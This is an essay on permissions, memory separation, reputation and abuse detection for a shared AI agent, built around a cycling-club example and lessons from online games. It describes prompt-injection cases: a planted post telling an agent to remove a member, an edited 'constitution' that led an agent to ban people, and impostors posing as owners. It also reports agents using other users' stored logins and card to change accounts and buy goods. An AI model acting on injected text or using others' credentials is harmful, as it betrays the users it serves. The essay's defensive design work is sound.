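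Yang and colleagues warn against relying on filtering requests. When they removed all requests except those of the most senior users before the input reached the model, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose by 15.3 points and Qwen3-30B's fell by 5.2, although the fall could be due to chance. A junior person's message may contain something the model needs to carry out a senior person's request. Putting a verified list of roles into the instructions also helped one model and harmed another. Harness-MU does more than either remedy, and all four models tested with it improved, so the warning doesn't refute it. But it was tested on the same benchmark, where the people are invented and every message is labeled with the correct sender. If an impostor gets past the identity check, the Gatekeeper will give the impostor the owner's permissions.

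### Separate memories

An agent with lasting memory can mix up its users even when nobody attacks it. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, put 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users into one shared memory. When the agent needed an app for one person, its memory search returned another user's login for that app 84.7% of the time. Across 54 ways of arranging the search, only dividing the memory by user eliminated the problem.

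The agents seldom used the wrong login under ordinary conditions. But when So and colleagues removed the user's login and presented another person's as if it were the user's, seven models used it in 80–94% of runs and changed the victim's account in up to 43% of runs. One agent used a stranger's saved card to buy the earbuds its user wanted, and it passed all nine of the test's checks because the purchase had gone through.

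Adding the owner's name to each stored login cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. When the memory recorded the wrong owner, much of the misuse came back. An attacker could exploit this by persuading the agent to record a false owner, so the name should come from the login system and never from the conversation.

Commercial products already separate users' memories. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account, while Mem0, a memory service for developers, stores everyone's memories together and filters each search by user. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which either method stopped leaks between users. Checking who owned each search result before the model received it also stopped them.

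A group also needs some shared memory. According to *AIM* (2026), an earlier design called Collaborative Memory gives each user a private store and adds a shared one with its own permissions. The system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) shares practical experience between users but keeps their preferences separate. In a cycling club, the agent could tell everyone that a café won't take bookings for more than 12 people, but not that one rider is recovering from surgery.

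### Permissions for a community chat

Suppose this cycling club has 300 members, five moderators and a public channel where strangers can ask about rides. The agent answers questions, keeps the calendar and helps the moderators with complaints. The club secretary set up the agent and is its operator.

| Request | Operator | Moderators | Members | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's rules, roles or tools | Yes, on a settings page and never in chat | No | No | No |
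| Read shared memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Public entries only |
| Add to shared memory | Yes | Yes | With a moderator's approval | No |
| Read or delete private memory | Own only | Own only | Own only | The agent keeps none |
| See complaints | Yes | Yes, except complaints about themselves | Only those they made | No |
| See addresses and emergency contacts | Yes, with a recorded reason | In an emergency, with a recorded reason | Own only | No |
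| Post an announcement | Yes | After confirming the text | No | No |
| Delete a message | Yes | Yes, and the software keeps a copy | Own only | Own only |
| Remove a member | Yes | When two moderators confirm | No | No |
| Spend the club's money | After confirming the amount | No | No | No |

The agent keeps no lasting memory for strangers, partly because of another case in *Agents of Chaos*. Two agents agreed to remember every conversation with a researcher who didn't own them, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. As operator, the secretary can't read members' private memories through the agent. The secretary could still open the database directly, but a thief who took over the secretary's chat account couldn't get the memories by asking the agent.

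The software should apply the table before it calls the model. If a stranger borrows the secretary's display name and asks for the complaints, the software finds no role for the stranger's account number and gives the model neither the complaints nor the tool that fetches them. The model then can't reveal the complaints, even if the stranger persuades it to try.

A request from a real moderator can be harder to handle. If a moderator asks about a complaint in a public channel, other readers may see an answer that only the moderator is allowed to see. The agent should post only what everyone in the channel is allowed to see and send the rest to the moderator privately. Ash got this wrong when it announced in a public channel that it would "reply silently via email only", which revealed that there was a secret.

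An attacker can also use prompt injection to act with a moderator's permissions. If a moderator asks the agent to summarize a long argument, one post in it may tell the agent to remove a member. The software should therefore give the agent only reading tools when it writes a summary. To remove a member, two moderators should each press a button that shows the member's name and sends the moderator's account number directly to the software.

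Documents need the same care. One researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added a list of banned members, so Ash removed people from the server. For this reason, only the operator can change the rules in the table, and they should be stored where nobody else can edit them.

The club has to settle a few matters in advance. If two moderators of equal rank give opposite orders, the agent should leave things as they are and ask the secretary. The software should look up roles for every request, or a moderator who resigned in the morning could still delete messages in the afternoon. The secretary also needs a way to recover a lost account, which Doug and Mira did not have. One option is a printed code that the software accepts only on the settings page.

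The games' approach works almost unchanged for tools and stored data, because a program can check an account number as easily for an agent as for a guild bank. It works less well for conversation, because a game command has a sender and a fixed meaning, while an agent has to interpret ordinary language, often from several people at once. Separate Workers reduce that problem but have drawbacks. They help less when the task is to help people talk to one another, since the agent then has to read what everyone wrote.

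In both settings, verifying a moderator's account doesn't verify who is using it, so a thief or the moderator's teenage son can use it to get the moderator's powers. The table also treats all 300 members alike, including one who joined this morning to cause trouble, unless the club lets people earn trust through their behaviour.

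## Using reputation to decide how far to trust a user

The cycling club could record how each member behaves and have the agent do more for those with a good record. Ultima Online's designers tried something similar. At first they made the towns safe but supplied no other tools, hoping to leave justice to the players. Koster (1998) recalls in *So Let's Get Practical* that players who wanted to catch criminals pointed out that they couldn't track who had done what, so the designers had the server track it.

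### One number for all behaviour

Each character had a single notoriety score, and despite the name, a high score was good. Stealing, looking through someone's bag or attacking a respectable character lowered it, while attacking a villain raised it, according to the official notes collected in UO Second Age's *1997 Patch Notes*. A character's name appeared blue if attacking them would lower the viewer's score, red if it would raise the score and grey if it would make no difference. Healers refused to revive characters with very low scores.

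Because all conduct counted toward a single score, a robber could repair his standing by killing monsters. From December 1997, a player could also lose some standing by casting a healing spell on a villain, so a poor score might belong to a murderer or to someone who had repeatedly healed murderers.

The score calculations also had faults. In October 1997, the company fixed one that had stopped wicked characters from ever regaining good standing and another that had raised scores many times too fast. On 12 November it erased everyone's score, partly because some players had lost notoriety for no apparent reason.

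Koster thought the system's main flaw was that it measured different kinds of behaviour on the same scale, which made it a poor way to identify criminals. Its replacement, which Ultima Online (1998) announced on 11 June, turned a character's name red for murder alone. Victims chose whether to report a killing, and five reports made the killer red, as Ultima Online Wiki's *The Murder System* explains. A thief's name turned grey for a short time. Most other conduct went into a separate score called karma, which mainly affected how computer-controlled characters behaved. Players couldn't lower each other's karma out of spite, according to Stratics' *Reputation FAQ*. (At launch, killing a cow lowered it by mistake.)

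A red name now had a clear meaning, but players could plan around the rule behind it. Sanderson (2000) points out in *Online Justice Systems* that reports expired after eight hours of play, so a careful killer could murder one person a day and stay blue. Other killers deliberately walked into a stranger's spell so that the game would mark the stranger as a criminal, whom anyone could kill without penalty. Sanderson, a game designer, once turned grey after hitting a companion by accident, and a passer-by killed and robbed him.

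The company responded with a second murder count that expired much more slowly, and a third, permanent count of how often a character had turned red. But Koster concluded that every version had failed. In *Rep systems* (Koster, 2006), he says they failed because they recorded bad behaviour, and a player could escape that record by starting a new character. A reader objected that an advanced character takes a long time to replace. Koster agreed, but replied that people who want to cause grief don't necessarily invest in their characters.

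### How later games score players

Four later systems differ in what they measure and what a low score costs.

| System | What it measures | Who sees it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Legends' Honor | Votes from other players, communication, teamwork and penalties | The player, and others if the level is high | Chat, signals to teammates and rewards |
| Overwatch's endorsements | Votes from other players, penalties and leaving matches early | Other players | Rewards, and which groups a player can join |
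| Dota 2's two scores | Behaviour and communication, separately | Mainly the player | Choice of opponents, ranked matches, pausing and item rewards |
| Counter-Strike's Trust Factor | Many kinds of conduct, some of it outside the game | Nobody sees the number, but some players get warnings about a companion's | Choice of opponents and teammates |

League of Legends, a team battle game, has five levels of Honor. Riot Games' *Patch 25.04 Notes* describe level 3 as neutral and levels 1 and 2 as signs of an active penalty. The patch reset everyone to level 3 in 2025, and new players start there too. According to a Riot Games help page, players at level 1 can talk to teammates but not opponents, and can send only two map signals in five seconds before a short lockout. The limit at levels 4 and 5 is seven. Penalised players can still play, but they have fewer ways to annoy others.

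Friends may trade votes, particularly when a good score brings prizes. Riot ties some loot chests to Honor, but it doesn't count votes between players who joined a match as a group. Koster warned that when rating someone takes almost no effort, nearly everybody ends up with the maximum score, and anything less looks like criticism. A reader of his essay had run a pet-shop forum where well-rated posts earned points that members could donate to animal shelters. Members who got a bad rating accused the voter of stealing food from pets.

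Overwatch, Blizzard's team shooting game, tried harder to prevent such trading, then partly gave up. It rewarded endorsements with experience points, and players could use endorsement levels to choose companions, as Engadget (2018) reported at launch. Den of Geek's *Overwatch 2 Endorsement System Explained* says that players of the sequel could give two endorsements per match, could endorse the same player only once every 12 hours, and could not endorse friends or opponents. The ban on endorsing friends applied to honest players as well as dishonest ones, and Blizzard lifted it because it discouraged people from praising good teammates, according to the company's *Defense Matrix Season 9 Update* (2024). Blizzard had also stopped penalising people who chose to play with friends.

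Blizzard's figures for Overwatch's endorsement system are encouraging. Abusive chat in competitive matches fell by more than 26% in the Americas and 16% in Korea within weeks, and the company later reported 40% fewer matches with disruptive behaviour, according to PC Gamer's *Overwatch's endorsement system has cut disruptive behavior by 40 percent*. But the same update gave players a new tool for forming groups, which may have reduced quarrels by itself. When Blizzard asked players whether endorsements had helped, they said yes, but that is weak evidence of cause, and I know of no independent test.

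In 2023 Dota 2, a team battle game from Valve, began scoring conduct separately from chat, much as Ultima Online had separated murder from everything else. Each score runs from 0 to 12,000, according to GamingOnLinux (2023). Players need a behaviour score of 3,000 to play ranked matches and 5,000 to pause a game, ONE Esports (2023) reported. A high-scoring player soon paused a match and left it paused, and the low-scoring players couldn't resume it for over an hour. Valve then let anyone end such a pause after five seconds, according to esports.gg (2023). The same patch fixed a bug that had wrongly set some players' scores to 0. Trusted users can use a privilege that only they hold to harm everyone else, so an agent's other users need some way to undo what a trusted user does.

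Valve reveals much less about Trust Factor, the score it gives players of its shooting game Counter-Strike. A player may be warned that a teammate's trust is "substantially lower", but Valve's only advice for raising a score is to be a positive member of the community. This secrecy makes the score harder to manipulate, but it also leaves innocent players with low scores unsure what to fix.

### Why newcomers pay

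A League of Legends player on level 1 can open a new account and start on level 3, but loses the old account's rank and possessions. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyze what happens when users lose nothing by starting over.

In their model, strangers meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other person loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up the history of their partner's current name, but can't tell whether the partner used another name before.

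When users can't change their names, others can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the last round, which removes the incentive to cheat. If names are easy to replace, a cheater can return under a new one and be treated like any other newcomer. In theory, users could still keep order by agreeing that everyone will cheat forever after a single offence, but then one vandal, or one person who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for the whole community.

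A sturdier arrangement is to let established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway until they have a record. Anyone who abandons a bad name must go through this again, so most people prefer to keep their name clean. Each time a newcomer is cheated, the newcomer loses 2 points compared with honest dealing and the established member gains only 1, so the community loses 1.

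If α is the share of members who leave and are replaced each round, the community loses α / (2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce. When a tenth leave each round, the loss is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 5.3%, and established members must cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do noticeably better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers get cheated too because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

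Distrusting newcomers harms the genuine ones. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. Friedman and Resnick also describe an online support group for parents of premature babies. The group discovered that a member who said she was 15 had deceived it for months. It began checking that people really were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

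An entry fee would avoid the mistreatment, but a fee high enough to deter rich members from cheating would shut out poor ones. Suppose each member expects to gain 10 units from taking part and could gain 1 more by cheating. If money matters a hundredth as much to a rich member as to a poor one, the fee for a new name has to reach about 100 units to deter the rich member. A poor member wouldn't join at that price, because the fee would far exceed the 10 units gained from taking part.

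### Fifteen days of probation

Instead of charging newcomers a fee, an operator can limit their access during a probation period. Suppose full access to an agent is worth $2 a day more to a user than limited access, and one abuse earns $30. Suppose also that the operator catches every abuse and closes the account, but the user can open another for free. The abuser then loses $2 for each day of the new probation, so abuse is unprofitable if probation lasts more than 15 days. If the operator catches only half the abuses, the expected loss halves and probation must last more than 30 days.

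Honest newcomers lose the same $32. If 1,000 people join in a month and 10 are abusers, the other 990 lose $31,680 in total. If probation prevents one abuse by each abuser, it is worthwhile only if each abuse does more than $3,168 of damage. But without probation, the abusers could open new accounts and attack every day. If probation prevents 300 abuses, it is worthwhile once each does more than about $106 of damage. An operator should therefore use victims' losses to decide whether to impose probation and an abuser's gains to set its length.

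Someone who has no ordinary use for the agent doesn't mind losing access worth $2 a day. Probation still slows them down, because with one account at a time they can attack only once every 16 days, which earns them less than $2 a day on average.

An attacker can avoid this limit by running many accounts. One who opens an account a day for 16 days can then use each account when its probation ends, replace it with a new one, and go back to earning $30 every day. One who opens 100 accounts at once can take $3,000 on the day their probation ends. The attacker can also keep a separate clean account for ordinary use, and so lose nothing while the others are on probation.

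The operator could require activity as well as time, as Riot does when it makes penalised players complete a number of matches without being reported. This works better in a game than with an agent, because a program can hold harmless conversations on 100 accounts more easily than it can play 100 convincing matches. According to Gamesear, Valve banned about 90,000 smurf accounts, which are spare accounts that skilled players use against weaker opponents, and said it could trace them to their owners' main accounts and punish those too. If that works, using a spare account puts the main one at risk. An AI operator that links accounts by device or internet connection can mistake a family or a library's visitors for one person, so it should check a link before restricting anyone's access.

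### What AI companies check

AI companies already vary access by payment, identity and purpose. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

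OpenAI has used several comparable schemes. In 2025, it set developers' usage limits according to how much they had paid and how long ago they first paid, and the top level required $1,000 and 30 days. That April, TechCrunch reported in *Access to future AI models in OpenAI's API may require a verified ID* that organisations might have to show a government identity document to use some advanced models. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which limits how many accounts a person can build up. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* that it was offering wider access for defensive security work to individuals who verified their identity and to companies that requested it for their teams.

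These schemes depend more on who the customer is than on a running score for conduct, which is probably right for the most dangerous abilities. If an abuse is worth $30,000 instead of $30, the earlier calculation gives a probation of 15,000 days, or about 41 years. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence of how someone would use help attacking a computer network. An application at least lets the company ask why an organisation needs the model, and gives it somebody to hold responsible.

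Splitting users between two versions is also easy to explain, but it creates an abrupt cutoff. Valve had this problem with Prime, an earlier Counter-Strike scheme that required a linked phone and a minimum rank. Prime "created a hard boundary" in the community, according to PC Gamer's *Valve's new CS:GO matchmaking system considers your overall behavior on Steam*. An independent security researcher may be as trustworthy as a bank's employee but much less able to pass an application. OpenAI's route for individuals reduces this problem for people who have the necessary documents.

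### Privacy and people without documents

An identity check exposes more about the users of an AI agent than about the players of a game. A record of someone's matches is seldom embarrassing, but their conversations with an assistant may cover an illness, a debt or a violent partner. In *What's in a Name?*, the sociologist Gary Marx lists protection and the free flow of communication among the reasons for anonymity, and accountability among the reasons against it. Friedman and Resnick give the example of support forums for people with AIDS, which could not function if members had to reveal who they were.

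They also propose a way to have much of both. An intermediary gives each person one permanent pseudonym for each community, without learning what it is. In their analogy, Ana writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she hasn't had one already, then signs the envelope, and the carbon copies that signature onto the sheet. Ana opens the envelope and has a signed pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. Encryption can do this electronically.

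An AI company could then ban Ana's pseudonym for good without knowing her name, and she couldn't get another. But a mistaken ban would be hard to escape, so the company would need a reliable way to correct it. An attacker could still pay other people to obtain pseudonyms and hand them over.

Ana also needs some proof of who she is before the intermediary will sign. Ford and Strauss (2008) suggest "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receives one online identity. This stops one person from collecting several identities, and it doesn't require a passport. Parties would be a slow way to enrol the users of a global chatbot, but a town library or a university could manage one. Operators can also accept different kinds of proof, such as a payment card, a document or an employer's confirmation, so that somebody who lacks one can use another.

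### Stolen accounts and patient attackers

Trusted accounts are worth stealing, and their owners may sell them. If completing probation costs an honest user $32 in lost access but a mature account sells for $10, an attacker will buy one, so probation adds only $10 to the cost of an attack. An owner who no longer uses the agent may accept almost any price. The operator can reduce this trade by suspending an account's extra access when its device, password and payment card all change at once, and restoring it after a new check. This will inconvenience people who have to change all three because their phone and wallet were stolen.

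Patient attackers are harder to spot because they behave like good customers until they attack. Koster noted that players in large, anonymous worlds may build up a good reputation so they can use it to commit one big offence. A system that raises a user's limits with every month of good conduct makes that offence more valuable.

The operator can prevent this by capping what a user could gain from one abuse at less than the user would expect to lose. If an account takes 60 days to replace and full access is worth $2 a day, losing it costs the user $120. If the operator catches half of all abuses, the expected loss is $60, so the user should be able to take less than $60 before someone checks. If the user could buy a similar account for $20, the cap falls to $10. These sums are too small for many useful tasks, so the operator should keep requiring approval for larger payments, however long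 the user has behaved well.

The table applies these points to an agent. The suggested uses are judgements, and an operator can combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How an attacker gets round it | Honest people it may exclude | What it could unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | Age many accounts, or buy one | Newcomers | More requests, and changes that the operator can reverse |
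| Payment card | Use a stolen or prepaid card | People without a card | Costly computing |
| Identity document | Borrow or steal an identity | People without papers, or who need anonymity | Messages to strangers, within a daily limit |
| Approved organisation | Take over an employee's account, or be the employee | Independent researchers | Specialist abilities, with records of their use |

### Reputation for an agent's users

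Ultima Online's separation of murder from other conduct also works well for AI agents. A shop that combined all conduct into one trust score would lower it for a customer who swore at the agent after a wrong answer, and might then refuse that customer a refund, while a polite thief would keep a high score. The shop should instead decide refunds on the customer's refund history, and use a record of abusive messages only to limit the customer's messages.

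Votes from other users are less useful for agents than for games. Nine other people may see what a player does in a match, but a private conversation with an agent usually has no witnesses. The operator therefore has to rely mainly on its own records.

Small groups may not need a score. Koster argues that word of mouth works better among 150 or fewer people who meet repeatedly. The cycling club has 300 members, but most of them probably ride with the same few dozen people each week.

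The club could therefore let members add to the agent's shared memory without a moderator's approval once a ride leader has met them on three rides. As at a pseudonym party, one person can't attend as several people. Regular riders wouldn't have to do anything extra, and a member who can't ride could ask two others to vouch for them. The agent would keep the previous version of each entry, so a moderator could restore the calendar before Sunday's ride even if a ten-year member filled it with false meeting points.

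## Detecting abuse and deciding who judges it

Restoring the cycling club's calendar is easier than deciding whether the ten-year member damaged it on purpose, made a mistake or had their account stolen. Online games have assigned such decisions to paid staff, ordinary players, volunteer arbitrators, juries and software.

### Paid staff

Simutronics, the company behind the text-based games GemStone III and DragonRealms, let players fight but prohibited attacks on "unsuspecting victims". Its staff decided who had broken the rule. According to Sanderson, who worked there, massacres were easy to judge but quarrels were much harder. If one player insulted another's ancestry and the other attacked, some staff thought the insult implied consent to a fight, while others thought consent had to be explicit. Either decision caused hard feelings, and judging these disputes took time the staff could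 have spent improving the game.

Sometimes the company could avoid having to judge players. Clerics in DragonRealms could revive dead characters, and players expected them to cast a protective spell first so that the dead character kept its skills. Some clerics deliberately skipped it. Staff took the spell away from several of them, who resented it, and then changed the code to close the loophole. Similarly, an operator that removes a harmful capability from an agent has to judge users' motives less often.

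### Ultima Online's player police

Ultima Online's designers wanted to avoid relying on administrators to police players. Koster told Sanderson that such policing had always either failed or made players resent the administrators, and that it took more skilled staff than a large commercial game could afford. He also objected on principle. According to *Raph Koster on Virtual Worlds vs Games (notes)*, he counted it as a failure when players solved a problem by "running to daddy", meaning the administrators.

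Players formed militias, but gangs of killers waited at busy spots and ambushed anyone who travelled without a large group. Koster concluded that the volunteers were too few and their punishments too mild. Since a killer could always start a new character, the player police were left with, in his words, "an empty shell in your jail cell". By May 1998 the company had stopped relying entirely on players for policing and had given its administrators a larger role.

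The rules of such games could also punish players for attacking someone who had robbed them. Sanderson describes a thief who empties a character's pocket. The game calculates whether the character notices the theft. If the character doesn't, the game treats an attack on the thief as a crime, even though the player can see that the coins are gone. Thieves used this immunity to taunt their victims. Sanderson's remedy was to let victims accuse anyone, with a penalty for false accusations. The game's records could then have settled many of these cases, since the server had moved the coins.

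### LambdaMOO after the assault

LambdaMOO, a text-based world that opened in 1990, struggled to judge a case despite excellent evidence. Its administrators, called wizards, had worn themselves out settling disputes. In December 1992 they announced that they would make only technical decisions, according to Stanford University's *The History of LambdaMoo*. This left the residents to govern themselves without a procedure for doing so.

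Three months later, a user called Mr. Bungle attacked several others in a crowded room, a case Julian Dibbell described in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (*The Village Voice*, 1993). Bungle used a program called a voodoo doll, which attributed actions to other users' characters that their owners hadn't written. With it, he showed two of the characters taking part in violent sexual acts. After the others threw him out, he continued from another room until an experienced user trapped his character in a cage. One of the victims later told Dibbell that she had been crying when she wrote about the attack.

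Nobody disputed what Bungle had done. The victim asked for his account to be deleted, and about 50 users supported her while about a dozen objected. Some argued that LambdaMOO couldn't legitimately delete the account because it had no rule against rape, or against almost anything else. About 30 people met to discuss it for nearly three hours without reaching a decision. Bungle came to the meeting and said his actions had no consequence for his real life. After most people had left, a wizard who had listened to the debate deleted the account on his own authority.

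Pavel Curtis, the chief wizard, then created a system of petitions and ballots that bound the wizards. To pass, a measure needed twice as many votes in favour as against, according to Stanford University's *The Government of LambdaMoo*. Residents used the system to set up arbitration, in which the two sides agreed on an arbitrator who could order any punishment up to deletion. Arbitrators were volunteers with at least four months' experience (Stanford University's *lambda moo*).

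In 1994 somebody brought charges against SamIAm, who had been the first to support deleting Bungle. Because the charges were delicate, LambdaMOO set aside the new procedure and barred him. Many users protested his treatment and arbitration in general. Proposals for a bill of rights and a constitution failed the next year. On 16 May 1996 the wizards took back control, saying that the line between technical and social decisions was less clear than they had believed.

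LambdaMOO's trouble was mostly over who had the authority to judge abuse. Better detection would have changed little, because everyone already knew who had done what. An agent's operator can avoid part of this trouble by publishing its main rules and naming who will judge violations before any occur. The operator can't completely hand over the final decision, because whoever controls the accounts can always overrule a vote, as LambdaMOO's administrators, called wizards, did.

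### League of Legends' jurors

Riot Games used juries on a much larger scale. From May 2011, experienced League of Legends players could vote on accused players in an online court called the Tribunal. A player's case reached the Tribunal only after others had reported them hundreds of times over dozens of matches. Riot picked up to five of those matches at random and showed jurors the chat, the scores and the reporters' comments, with the players' names removed. About 100 to 150 jurors voted on each case, and the majority decided (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015, *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*).

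Riot also tried to get jurors to vote carefully. It limited how many cases they could see in a day, made them spend a minimum time on each and let them skip difficult ones. At first it also paid them about two US cents' worth of game currency for each "correct" vote, meaning one that agreed with the majority. Rewarding agreement discourages random clicking, but it also encourages jurors to guess how others will vote.

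In April 2013, Blackburn and Kwak collected the 1.46 million cases available from North America, western Europe and South Korea, which included 10.9 million reports from 6 million matches. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* describes how they trained a model to predict the verdicts from 534 measurements, covering how people played, who reported them and what they wrote in chat.

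The best predictor of a guilty verdict was the tone of the accused player's messages, measured with a list of 1,034 English words that volunteers had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. The next best predictors were the number of teammates who had reported verbal abuse and the number of messages the accused had sent. Skill mattered less, and players with the best ratio of kills and assists to deaths were about as likely to be punished as those with the worst. The average difference in tone was also tiny, with punished players scoring 5.725 and pardoned ones 5.779 on a nine-point scale. Tone may help a model that combines many clues, but it would be very unreliable for judging one person on its own.

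The full model's area under the curve was 0.80, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen punished player as more suspicious than a randomly chosen pardoned one 80% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The model was better at recognising cases with an overwhelming majority for pardon (0.88) than for punishment (0.75).

The paper's summary says the model was right "about 80% of the time", a figure easily mistaken for accuracy. By Kwak and colleagues' count, jurors punished about 84% of the accused, so a useless program that always answered "punish" would agree with about 84% of verdicts.

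Riot had said that its own staff agreed with the jurors about 80% of the time and were less lenient. Blackburn and Kwak compare this with their model's 0.80 and suggest that the model could replace the jury with no real loss of accuracy. This doesn't follow, because the two numbers measure different things and the model learned to copy the jurors, including their mistakes. Blackburn and Kwak's more modest proposal, that a model could pick out the clearest cases and leave the borderline ones to people, has better support. They also argue that wrongly punishing someone is worse than wrongly pardoning them, since an innocent player may leave for good, while a guilty one who carries on will probably come before the Tribunal again.

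Verdicts also differed by region. Korean jurors pardoned the player in 17.1% of reports of abusive language, compared with 9.7% in western Europe. But when players were reported for deliberately helping the other team, Korean jurors voted overwhelmingly to punish in 48% of cases, compared with 24% in western Europe. Players may also have behaved differently between regions, but an operator with reviewers in several countries should give them some of the same cases to see whether they agree.

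### Who reports, and why

The Tribunal depended on reports, but most witnesses didn't make any. Four teammates, and often all nine other players, could see an offence, yet the median number of reports was one, even among matches that had any. Asking for reports seemed to help. Kwak and colleagues found that when someone used the word "report" in the chat that both teams could read, the odds that an opponent reported a player for deliberately losing were about 16 times higher, even though opponents benefit from such behaviour. Teammates probably asked more often when the offence was blatant, so asking probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

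Players give both generous and spiteful reasons for reporting. *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (Yin, Shen and Xiao, 2026) surveyed 98 people who had used reporting systems and interviewed 19. On a five-point scale, improving the game for everyone scored 4.59 as a motive, and personal satisfaction or closure scored 3.10. In the interviews, one person admitted that they used to report people "for fun, if I lost or something". Another admitted to doing it when in a bad mood, to players who might only have been having a bad day.

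Trust depended partly on what happened after a report. People wanted to know whether the player they had reported was punished, and if not, why. One interviewee had received notices that action was taken but thought them a placebo because they didn't specify the punishment. Others distrusted a company's report system because they thought the company cared only about money. Most trusted human judges more than AI to understand context, though some pointed out that people make mistakes and couldn't read 100,000 reports a day. The sample is small and self-selected, so these answers are better evidence of why people distrust these systems than of how many do.

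Griefers can abuse a reporting system that punishes players automatically. Dota 2 muted players after enough reports of abusive communication, and players complained that others used this to get innocent people muted. One of Yin and colleagues' interviewees called reporting "kind of a joke" because a few friends could report someone together without evidence. Making reporting harder would discourage some of this abuse, but another interviewee said they would report almost nobody if they had to fill in a form on a website.

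The operator of a shared agent can keep reporting easy while limiting the harm false reports can do. A report should open a case but never restrict anyone by itself. Five friends who report together should count as roughly one source. Reports should point to the operator's own copy of a message, because screenshots are easy to fake. If one club member accuses another of telling the agent to delete the ride list, the moderator can look up which account sent the instruction.

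The moderator also needs to see what the agent read before it acted, because a prompt injection may have caused the action. Penalties for false reports should apply only to deliberate lies, or people who are honestly mistaken will stop reporting. If the log repeatedly contradicts someone's accusations, that is reasonable evidence that they are lying.

### Software that looks for abuse

Software can find abuse that nobody reports, but checking everything costs money. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) studies how to choose what to check in the shooting game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. Its publisher, Activision, uses a program called ToxMod to analyse players' voices and words for abuse. The data cover 207 million observations, each of one player in one match, from the month after the game's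 release in November 2023.

Their method predicts how likely a player is to be abusive in the coming match, using eight facts such as skill, recent reports and whether the player has joined with friends. It listens when

*predicted chance of abuse* + *δ* × *uncertainty* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of listening and *δ* sets how much the company will spend on learning. At first the uncertainty is high, so the method listens to many players who are unlikely to be abusive. As it learns, it concentrates on the likelier ones.

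The researchers tested this on matches that ToxMod had already analysed. They hid the results and revealed only those each method selected. They compared the new method with a simpler one that monitored players at random and kept monitoring anyone it had caught. The largest relative improvement, 51.5%, came when both could check 30% of the observations. The new method then found 72% of the abuse and the simpler one found 48%. Circumstances therefore predicted abuse better than a player's record of being caught.

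Playing with friends was one of the strongest predictors of flagged speech. Friends may talk more, giving ToxMod more to flag, and some of what it flags may be joking that offends nobody present. The study counts as abuse whatever ToxMod flagged, so a better score means finding more of those flags, including any mistaken ones.

ToxMod flagged only 0.037% of the observations. When abuse is this rare, most of the flags from even a good detector can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of an agent's 1,000,000 conversations are abusive, and a detector flags 95% of the abusive ones and 1% of the others. It flags 950 abusive conversations and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

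A second check can make flags much more reliable. Suppose it confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the mistaken ones. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, about 63% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the two checks together miss 145 of the 1,000 abusive conversations, compared with 50 for the first alone.

The benefit shrinks quickly if both checks make the same mistakes. For example, two language models may both mistake a crime novelist for a criminal. Throughout the table, the second check recognizes 90% of genuine abuse. Only the number of the first detector's mistakes that it repeats changes.

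| Checks | Abusive conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Second check repeats 5% of its mistakes | 855 | About 500 | 63% |
| Second check repeats half of them | 855 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Second check repeats all of them | 855 | 9,990 | 8% |

In the worst case, the second check makes detection slightly worse, because it misses some real abuse and clears none of the wrongly flagged users. An operator should therefore test it on conversations that the first detector has wrongly flagged. A test on ordinary conversations could show an error rate of only 5% and miss the problem. Checks that use different evidence are more likely to be independent than two models reading the same text. For a suspicious refund, for example, the second check could use payment records.

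If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the first detector alone creates about 912 hours of review work. An independent second check reduces this to about 113 hours.

Counting flags against an account can wrongly single out people who just use the agent a lot. If each innocent conversation has a 1% chance of a false flag, someone who has 300 innocent conversations has about a 95% chance of at least one. Novelists and security researchers would collect flags even faster. An operator should compare the number of flags with how much the person uses the agent, and read some of the conversations before deciding anything.

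### A complete log without a witness

Private conversations with an agent rarely have a human witness, but the agent's records are unusually good evidence. Activision has to analyse speech to learn what its players said, while an agent's operator can store the full text along with every payment, email or deletion. LambdaMOO's residents had to decide what to do about an attack they all knew had happened in public, whereas an agent's operator may be the only one who can discover an attack in a private conversation.

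The log doesn't record everything that matters. It can show that an account asked for help finding spyware on "my phone", but not whose phone it was or who was typing. It also doesn't show what a user did with a harmful answer after copying it. The operator shouldn't ask the agent to supply the missing information, because a user who has manipulated the agent may also have manipulated its explanation.

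Outsiders can supply some of the missing evidence if they have a way to complain. Every message an agent sends to a stranger should therefore name the company that runs the agent and give an address for complaints. It should also include a reference number so that the operator can find the conversation that produced it.

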